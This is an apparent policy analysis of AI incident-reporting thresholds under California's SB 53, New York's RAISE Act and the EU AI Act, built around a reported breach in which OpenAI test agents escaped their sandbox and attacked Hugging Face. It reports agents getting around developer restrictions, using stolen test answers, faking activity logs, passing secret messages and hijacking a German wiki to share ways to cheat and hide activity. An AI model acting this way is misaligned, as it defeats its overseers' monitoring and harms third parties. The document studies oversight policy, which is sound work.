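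Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

Arnold and Llerena quickly set aside SB 53's three harm-based limbs because the breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss. In ordinary terms, the loss-of-control limb comes closest to describing what happened, since the models went where their developer had tried to stop them from going, but it does not apply because nobody was hurt.

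The harm requirement makes the duty to report depend on who the victim is. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's computers and the break-in had harmed a patient, OpenAI would have had to report it under the loss-of-control limb. Yet the state's need to know about the models' behavior would have been no greater than in the real case.

### The deception limb

That leaves the deception limb, whose elements concern the model's deception of its developer, the setting of that deception and the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach may meet some of these elements, but that it is far less clear whether it meets them all.

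The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. On another reading, they used every available means to complete the task, which is disobedient but not deceptive. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence published in August makes deception more likely. The evaluation group METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log looks much more like subverting a developer's monitoring than leaving a sandbox does.

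The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers deception only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. If the exception covered every evaluation, developers could avoid reporting any deception during testing, when they are most likely to see it.

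Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. A breach with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They accept that autonomous hacking ability could make a model's actions more serious, but most improvements in AI could do the same.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however, covers both a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both in one incident. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this shows a greater risk of the same conduct against a bank or a power company. The lawyer would still have to connect the breach to harm on the required scale, and SB 53 gives no method for doing so.

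An event must meet every element to be reportable, so moderate doubt about each one can make it unlikely that the event qualifies. Suppose a company's lawyers put the chance of deception at 60%, the chance that the evaluation exception does not apply at 80%, and the chance of materially increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If these are independent, s is only about 14%. If a report would cost $200,000, the fine is $1 million, and discovery is certain, reporting saves the company money only when s is above 20%. The company would therefore not report, even though it thought two of the three elements were more likely than not to be met.

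Arnold and Llerena also object to the order of the law's requirements. A developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception, or increased the danger to the public, until somebody has investigated it. The reporting duty exists to produce that information, but under the deception part of the definition, a company has to report only if it already has the information.

### What California officials concluded

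Two committees of the California State Assembly discussed the breach at a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the machine-generated transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the state had learned of the breach, and of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, from voluntary public disclosures.

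Snow did not say which threshold he meant or whether his office had considered the deception limb, and he spoke before METR published its findings on the faked logs. Earlier in the same hearing, John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, had said he couldn't yet give a definitive legal classification because the company had not finished its investigation. Snow's remark is therefore weak evidence of what the deception limb covers, though it is good evidence of how the state was applying the law in August.

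Officials may have had a higher threshold in mind than the one in the Act. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out incidents involving deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the witnesses that it had to be reasonably foreseeable that a loss of control would lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the Act requires only one injury.

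Bauer-Kahan still criticized the law, saying that it left "gaping holes" in the information the state needs to manage a serious cyberattack and that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. She also said it was no secret when the law passed that no company met its thresholds, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took her to mean the level of danger that makes an incident reportable. She more likely meant the computing power and revenue thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, because she then called the 50-person standard a separate, "secondary" problem.

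The computing power threshold alone excludes some events. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of her company's incidents involved a model below the frontier. Reporting incidents that involve such models is voluntary, however serious the incidents are.

### The lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. Xinhua lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not list failure to report a critical safety incident. That fits Snow's view that OpenAI had no duty to report, but doesn't confirm it, since prosecutors choose the claims they expect to prove most easily. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues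 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but that it had made only 27 of these cases public. If that is right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the cases at most. The attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, but a state can use that tool only once it suspects something. Some of the 80 cases may have been trivial, so the figure can't be used as it stands to calculate the reporting duty's recall. If true, though, the allegation shows that a single company can have dozens of loss-of-control incidents in a period with no catastrophes.

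### The case for a narrow duty

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the result, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean the duty to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is a good reason to have a threshold. AI companies suffer phishing, lost laptops and software flaws as other businesses do, and a state office that received a notice of each would have less time for incidents specific to AI. But the spokesperson's answer doesn't explain why the threshold should be as high as it is, because a legislature could exclude all of those incidents and still cover a case in which a developer's own models escape from testing and attack a third party.

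Supporters also value narrowness for its own sake. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary on the newly signed law, praises it for leaving room for experimentation and basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Most of its argument concerns which developers the law covers and the absence of prescriptive technical rules, so it only indirectly supports a high threshold for incidents. It also says that the reporting provisions should produce the information lawmakers need to refine the rules, but three of the four limbs exclude demonstrated risks that harm nobody.

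SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even when nothing has changed. The Reason commentary warns that these summaries could become a formality that buries real insights. A low incident threshold could have the same effect if it filled the portal with routine failures.

The text is also narrow for a political reason. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Wiener still considers SB 53 strong, though he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The need for Newsom's signature explains why California got this threshold, and a narrow law may well have been better than none, but neither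 point is evidence that the threshold works.

Another defence is that the state has other sources of information. It learned of the breach without a mandatory report, and Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic's disclosures are the better evidence for voluntary reporting because the company found the cases itself. OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent had attacked it, when silence would have been risky. According to Mission Local, OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, but the public did not know until Reuters reported it in September.

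Employees are another possible source. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that, because a company need not report the specifics of a risk until harm has occurred, the law leaves too much of the responsibility for warning the state to individuals who may lose their jobs. They overlook the deception limb, but they are right that for any other danger the duty to report begins too late to serve as a warning.

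### Disasters that are public but not understood

The second premise of the critics' argument, that catastrophes become public at once, is weaker than the first. People would notice a disaster with 50 casualties, but they might not know that an AI model had contributed to it. An outbreak would fill hospitals without showing that someone had used a chatbot to make the pathogen, and the best evidence of that might be in the developer's records. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which cyberattacks had come through a frontier model. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's announcement came five days after the victim's.

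The company would also know things about a public disaster that outsiders could not. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to learn about the July breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. In an August letter to OpenAI, members of the U.S. House of Representatives could say only that the intrusion appeared to have happened multiple days before the company became aware of it. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI let in, examined an 18-day period and agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards and response had been.

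These are good reasons to want a report after a catastrophe, but they give little support to SB 53's reporting requirement because the report is so short. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. A company could meet all four requirements in a paragraph without answering any of the questions that Arnold and Llerena raise. OpenAI's voluntary account of the breach contained more than SB 53 requires.

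A lower threshold would therefore have helped the state mainly by bringing it reports of earlier events, and little by bringing it a report of the breach itself. Snow told the committees that OpenAI had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack and had failed to fix the problem before they breached another company. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The public did not know about these near misses, and a report on them could have reached the state before Hugging Face was harmed. Cal OES might not have understood such a report or persuaded OpenAI to change its testing, but it would have had several weeks to try.

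### A test on ten incidents

The Hugging Face breach is one case. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for gaps more systematically, using ten incidents and a framework of their own. The framework sorts incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination (*escalate*), those that call for information sharing or support (*alert*), and those that need no international response (*discard*). Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

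1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, assessors escalate it whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
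5. Did a recognized type of harm occur, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries?

Gomez and colleagues then asked where each incident would end up, and varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

| Result | Incidents |
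|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by state-sponsored hackers using Claude; mass production of sexualized deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns using AI-written news; planting of Russian propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
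| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign. It had more trouble with harm that builds up from many small events. The deepfakes and the psychological harm reached the "escalate" group only because the fourth criterion let assessors combine thousands of cases. Even then, neither reached the "severe" level in any single category on the numerical scale, so the decision to escalate them seems to have rested partly on judgment.

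Gomez and colleagues draw from this exercise four design patterns that cause under-detection in existing rules, including SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

The problem most relevant to catastrophic thresholds is that a definition may require confirmed harm even when an authority needs to hear about the danger beforehand. A developer may see that someone has copied its model's weights, but any harm will happen on computers it cannot observe, so it may never learn that the threshold has been crossed. The researchers contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The researchers would allow reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the result.

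Some definitions also assess each incident separately. SB 53 counts casualties and damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones. Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but no individual image would come close to a catastrophic threshold. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), by contrast, requires financial firms to combine technology incidents that have the same root cause.

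Some thresholds are also hard to test. To apply the fundamental-rights part of the EU definition, a developer would have to identify every relevant legal obligation and work out how a breach of each would appear in its data. SB 53's figures are clear, but they exclude moderately severe events, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA again falls between the two, with several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

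Legal definitions can also treat continuing harm as if it were a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date, so no reporting deadline starts to run. The proposed remedy comes from banking, where firms monitor fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. AI developers would similarly report an abnormal rise in the rate of harm, once the industry had agreed how to measure it.

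The study provides only limited evidence about the laws. The researchers ran the incidents through their own framework and inferred the gaps in SB 53 and the EU Act from the wording. They did not apply each law's definition to all ten incidents, so their results don't show what share of incidents either law would miss. They also chose the ten to cover a range of dangers, so the five escalations don't show how often serious incidents happen. An incident that needs no international response may still matter to a state. The framework discards the case of a developer that had flagged a future school shooter and told nobody, because the AI did not cause the attack, but many Californian officials would want to know about it.

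Gomez and colleagues also took SB 53's definition from the Labor Code, where the clause on model weights counts property damage as a qualifying harm. The reporting duty does not count it, so the gap for stolen weights is wider than they describe.

Under the framework, assessors would probably have escalated the Hugging Face breach at the third criterion, since models that leave their sandbox and attack another company are clearly a loss-of-control case. They would not have had to decide whether the models were deceptive or estimate the risk of a billion-dollar loss. They would still have had to use some judgment, because the coding agent that targeted a software maintainer was also a loss-of-control case but received only an alert.

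### The first official count

The State of California says its first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and no count has come out yet. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. OpenAI knew about the breach by 21 July, so the 15-day deadline for any report it owed would have passed by 5 August.

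If Cal OES keeps to the view Snow expressed, the summary will omit the Hugging Face breach, regardless of what OpenAI has told officials voluntarily. It could then list no incidents for a year in which about 700 AI agents attacked another company. A count of one or two would be far more informative. The public would almost certainly have heard of an AI catastrophe in 2026, so any incident on the list would probably be a smaller injury or a case of dangerous deception that the state learned about because the law required a company to report it.

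## Vague definitions and defensive over-reporting

A lower threshold brings in reports of smaller events, but it can also bring in more reports than an authority can use. Companies send more defensive reports when unclear wording leaves them unsure whether many events are reportable, a heavy penalty makes it risky not to report them, and reporting takes little effort. In the cost model, s is then well above zero for many events, while the cut-off s\* is close to zero.

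American banks have worked under all three conditions for decades. Since 1996 they have had to file a *suspicious activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, on any activity they consider suspicious. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the government left "suspicious" vague on purpose. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, and money launderers get around that rule by splitting deposits into smaller sums. A vague standard gives them no fixed threshold to stay under. A compliance officer took between half an hour and three hours to fill in a report. Failing to report cost AmSouth Bank $50 million, but banks were not fined for reporting innocent customers.

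### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts's model has two players, a government and a bank, and one money transfer. Neither player knows whether the transfer is laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it, which either produces a warning sign or doesn't, and the result is right more often than not. The government sees only whether the bank has filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it can investigate unreported transfers too. It fines the bank only if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

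To illustrate the formulas with invented figures, suppose that 10% of transfers are laundering and that the bank's warning sign is right 90% of the time, for both laundering and legal transfers. Of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering. The sign appears for 90 of those and for 90 of the 900 legal transfers. A transfer with the sign therefore has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one without it has a chance of 10 in 820, or 1 in 82.

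The government gains ρh from a prosecution, where h is the harm from laundering and ρ is the share of that harm that a prosecution prevents. An investigation with a chance I of discovering the truth costs kI². If the transfer has a chance q of being laundering, the government maximises qρhI − kI² by choosing I = qρh/(2k). With ρh at $20,000 and k at $10,000, I equals q, so the government investigates reported transfers with a 50% chance of discovering the truth and unreported ones with a one in 82 chance.

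Now suppose monitoring costs $20 per transfer and a report costs $100. A bank that monitors every transfer and reports only those with a warning sign spends $38 per transfer on average. This is worth the money if the fine is at least about $35,000, because the bank avoids the fine for most of the laundering it would otherwise have missed. For a transfer without a warning sign, the chance of a fine is 1/82 × 1/82, or one in 6,724. If the fine is above $672,400, the expected fine on such a transfer is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything.

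| Fine | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $4,200 | Does not monitor or report | No reports | 10% |
| $35,000 to $672,000 | Monitors and reports only warning signs | 50% | 45% |
| Above $672,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 10% | 10% |

For fines between $4,200 and $35,000, the model has no stable outcome in which both players follow a fixed plan. Raising the fine from nothing to $100,000 more than quadruples prosecutions, but raising it to $1 million eliminates that gain, because a government that receives a report on every transfer learns no more about any of them than if it received none. Society is then worse off than with no fine, because the bank has also spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

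Takáts proposes three remedies:

- The government could lower fines until banks stop reporting transfers that they do not really suspect.
- It could guarantee banks with good reporting records a period without fines.
- It could charge a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less informative and the bank that files it does not bear this cost. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changed behavior without adding to banks' overall costs.

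With the figures above, a $100 fee would double the highest fine that wouldn't make the bank report everything, to about $1.3 million. If a report cost $2, no fine would work without a fee, because it would have to exceed about $18,500 to make the bank monitor, but any fine above about $13,400 would make the bank report everything. Takáts expected technology to worsen the problem by making reports cheaper, as software that writes them would.

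The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by half, the government investigates unreported transfers harder, which makes it riskier not to report them, and the highest safe fine drops by a third.

These remedies suit AI developers less well than banks. Takáts describes banks as honest informants about other people's crimes, but an AI developer must often report its own failures, and a lower fine would give it more reason to hide them. Reporting may also already bring developers heavy official scrutiny, which would discourage reports just as Takáts's fee does, so a state that added a real fee could lose reports it needs.

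### American filing figures

Takáts found that US data up to 2004 fitted the model. Total fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by an average of 20,381 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by 44,531 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

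This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a few years of national totals. Prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as staff moving to terrorism cases after September 2001. Counts of laundering prosecutions also leave out cases in which a report helped convict someone of fraud or drug trafficking. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the remedies as suggestions for debate. The *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* published the final version of Takáts's article in 2011.

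The volume of suspicious activity reports has kept rising. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, compared with 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 and fewer than 700,000 a year in Takáts's data. Banks and other businesses also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

FinCEN does not say what share of suspicious activity reports are used. Most of its figures instead measure how often investigations involve filings. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators had at least one filing of some kind about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. In five FBI programs, between 15% and 48% of active investigations had links to suspicious activity or cash reports. These figures show that many investigations benefit from the database, but that would be true even if most of the reports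 in it were useless.

By a rough calculation from the same FBI data, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects in those five programs. The true share of useful reports must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database and a report may help years later. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users, and 91% found the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey shows.

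Banks file some surplus reports because FinCEN's rules require them, not as a defensive measure. These include about 80% of reports on marijuana businesses, which record only that a customer is in that trade and flag nothing suspicious, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Changing the rules would reduce the number of these reports, but clearer wording or lower fines would not.

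In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators tried to reduce defensive filing. They told banks that a transaction just under $10,000 does not by itself require a report, and that banks need not document a decision not to file, which makes not filing less work. The filing figures for fiscal 2025 end in September, so they cannot show whether this guidance worked. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* says FinCEN attributes $10 billion in savings to its deregulatory efforts, but lower costs for banks do not necessarily mean better reports. By Takáts's reasoning, making reports cheaper to file could even lead banks to file more unnecessary ones.

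### Stricter supervision in Italy

Research on Italian banks comes closer to measuring precision. In *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture*, Aziani and Nazzari (2023) estimated that on average one new report in 19 provided relevant information, a precision of about 5%. A reporting system with such low precision can still be worth having. FATF, the international standard-setter in this field, found in *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* that the reports help to start investigations, disrupt complex laundering schemes and trace criminal money.

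Inspections led Italian banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, according to Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, which suggests that pressure on the banks did not produce only defensive reporting. The study used data from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period.

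This happened even though Italy's penalties are as one-sided as those in Takáts's model. Authorities punish a failure to report but not an excess of unfounded reports, according to the non-technical summary by Gara and colleagues. The result is still compatible with the model, in which more pressure improves reporting up to a point that Italian banks may not have reached. Inspections also differ from fines for missed cases because inspectors can examine how a bank looks for suspicious activity and tell it to improve, which helps it find more of the cases that matter.

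Some of the Italian evidence is less favorable. Partly to reduce useless reports, Italy, like other countries, moved from fixed reporting criteria to a *risk-based approach*, which relies more on the bank's own judgment. *Type I, Type II Errors and Deterrence in Anti-Money Laundering* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found a trade-off under the new approach between accurate reporting and deterring crime. The head of Italy's financial intelligence unit still says the country needs better reports, not more of them, according to the blog of the School of Banking, a training company.

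### How surplus reports hide serious ones

How much surplus reports harm an AI authority depends on how many reports it can read. Suppose 10,000 events occur in a year, 20 of them serious, and the staff can read 100 reports.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 10 | 1,018 |
| Serious events reported, out of 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Precision | 50% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 25% | 90% |
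| Serious events found by reading up to 100 reports at random | 5 | 1.8 on average |

Under the narrow definition, the staff read all ten reports and find all five serious events. Under the broad one, they read about a tenth of the reports and find about two of the 18 serious events on average, with a 15% chance of finding none. They would have to read about 283 reports to find five on average. The authority therefore learns about fewer serious events under the broad definition, even though it receives more than three times as many reports of them.

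But the staff would probably not choose reports at random. To do better than under the narrow definition, they need to choose 100 reports that include more than 5 serious ones, and a random choice would include 1.8 on average. A sorting method that picked out 90% of the serious reports and 8% of the trivial ones would leave them with about 96 reports, 16 of them serious. With sorting of that quality, the broad definition is far better, because sorting cannot find the 15 serious events that companies never reported under the narrow one.

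An AI model could sort 1,018 short reports quickly and cheaply. One official could also read them all in about six and a half weeks, at 15 minutes each, so a state could provide enough staff to handle this volume. FinCEN receives far more, 4.8 million reports, and its users mostly search them (63.9 million times in fiscal 2025) instead of reading them in order. A trivial report does little harm in a database if no search brings it up. But searching works when an investigator already has a name to look for, and an authority that wants early warning of a new kind of AI failure doesn't have one.

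How well reports can be sorted depends on what they contain. Reports under SB 53 can be very short, and lawyers who report defensively may describe serious and trivial events in much the same cautious terms. An AI sorter that learned from past reports might also give a low rank to unfamiliar kinds of failure, which the authority most needs to hear about. Officials could check for this by reading a random sample of the reports the sorter rejected. If companies also use AI to write reports, reporting takes less work and the number of reports rises. Ziosi lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

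### The breadth of the first RAISE Act

No published data show over-reporting under any AI incident law. The prediction that such laws will cause it rests on the experience of banks and on the wording and penalties of each law.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act seemed likely to cause defensive over-reporting. It required developers to report a model doing something that no user had requested if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It set no minimum for the increase, whereas California's provision on deception at least requires a "materially" increased risk. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair a website, and the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it without permission. Nobody requested that, but it is debatable whether it shows an increased risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Such events may also be common. Arnold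 and Llerena cite a finding by METR that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

The penalties were high enough to make lawyers cautious. If they estimated a 5% chance that the password incident was reportable, a 30% chance that a failure to report it would be discovered, and a fine of $10 million, the expected cost of not reporting was $150,000. The developer would then file a report that cost $20,000 but not one that cost $200,000. For a later violation, the fine could reach $30 million, and at that maximum the developer would report at either cost. A developer with thousands of similar events in its logs might have tried to report them in bulk, but the Act did not make clear whether it could.

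The words "demonstrable evidence", however, could have reduced reporting, because a developer could argue that a single odd event demonstrated nothing. The law also applied to only a few large companies. New York replaced the wording before the duty took effect, so nobody will know how many reports it would have produced. The amendment answered Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity, but it also removed from the definition most events that had caused no harm. Lawmakers could have kept theft of model weights as a reportable event and deleted the test of increased risk, which would have made that part of the definition both clear and broad.

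Arnold and Llerena argue for wider reporting duties than the states now have. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, and they think the states can cover more events because each report requires so little. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies file some reports periodically instead of after each event, and that laws let companies combine and anonymize them. They also want officials to be able to adjust the definition, since some events may become less important to report once people understand them.

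Takáts's model implies a risk in this plan, because making reports easier to file encourages companies to send unnecessary ones. Periodic reports reduce the risk. One quarterly summary with 300 minor events in a table gives an official far less to process than 300 separate notices, and the table would show whether the events were becoming more frequent.

### The breadth of the EU definition

The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems is more likely to produce a flood of reports. It will cover ordinary products such as recruitment software, which many companies make and which may fail routinely. Many of these companies will have compliance departments that can file reports cheaply. In that respect they are more like banks than like the few frontier developers.

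The wording also makes it hard to rule events out. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and the definition includes harm the system led to only indirectly. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank applicants, a manager interviews the top ten, and a rejected applicant complains of age discrimination. The tool's provider may have no access to the manager's reasons, but it would have to decide whether discrimination probably occurred, whether the ranking probably contributed to it, and whether this infringed an obligation under EU law that protects fundamental rights.

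An event is reportable if it meets any one of the four limbs, so a small chance of meeting each limb raises s, the overall chance that the event is reportable. If a provider's lawyers give each limb an independent 10% chance of being met, s is 34%. In California's deception limb, by contrast, extra doubts lower s. Member states will set the fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. With a €15 million fine and a 30% chance of discovery, an event with an s of 34% would be worth reporting even if the report cost €1 million.

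The Commission's proposed large-scale test for the fundamental-rights limb would reduce the doubt. The rejected applicant's complaint would then probably not be reportable, unless the same fault affected many applicants. But the guidance can't change the Act, and a cautious provider might worry that a court would read the limb literally.

### Comments on the draft guidance

Law firms mostly welcomed the Commission's attempt to clarify the definition. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the term "serious incident" was abstract until the draft guidance made it concrete. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the Act's undefined or vaguely described terms, which confuse companies setting up compliance and reporting procedures. This criticism is about confusion rather than the number of reports, and confusion can also lead companies not to report. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission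 publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) does mention reporting fatigue, the danger that people stop paying attention when there are too many reports.

Overlapping laws may also cause over-reporting, because one event can produce several reports even when each law is clear. A hospital's AI tool, for instance, might be subject to rules on medical devices and data protection as well as the AI Act. The European Commission asked for examples of how the Act's new reporting duty would interact with other reporting regimes.

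Civil society groups also responded, including the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group that reviewed the draft paragraph by paragraph. The lab published an expanded version of its answers in Pandit (2025), *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*, because the consultation form had imposed "an extremely short character limit".

The Commission has time to use these comments. The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). There can therefore be no data on defensive reporting under Article 73 before December 2027. The law also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that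 a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A single office that receives many reports may spot duplicates and patterns more easily than 27 national authorities would.

### Reports from model developers so far

The separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models is already in force, and it has produced at least one report that the law may not have required. OpenAI told the Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event did not obviously meet the definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. The Commission confirmed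 receiving the report but did not say when, or under which provision OpenAI filed it.

Hennis suggests why a company might report an event below the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This reduces the legal risk of reporting. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

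The report may have been defensive, but it was still useful because it concerned AI agents that had taken over someone else's website. OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. At least with these two developers, the Commission's problem so far has been too little information.

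## How vague definitions let companies stay silent

The same vague wording can lead a bank to report almost everything and give an AI developer grounds to report nothing. Suppose lawyers could reasonably estimate the chance that an event is reportable at anywhere from 10% to 60%. A nervous company will report the event based on the 60% estimate, while a company that would rather not report can use the 10% estimate to justify staying silent.

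A company engages in strategic narrowing when it chooses the low figure because it is convenient. A company that is honestly uncertain reads the definition as well as it can, and would keep to its reading even if that meant sending a report. Concealment is hiding an event that the company believes is reportable. The authority may receive no report in all three cases, so only evidence of what the company believed can distinguish them.

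A company that settled on its reading of the definition before the event, or asked the authority to confirm it, was probably trying to get the law right. A reading that first appears after an embarrassing event deserves more suspicion. A legal opinion is weak evidence of good faith, because honest and evasive companies would both want one on file. In the EU, where the Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, a lawyer's memo can lower the expected fine even if its reading turns out to be wrong.

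### The German wiki incident

In May 2026, AI agents began writing to DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter revealed the episode for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and turned the site into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages and told one another where to find them.

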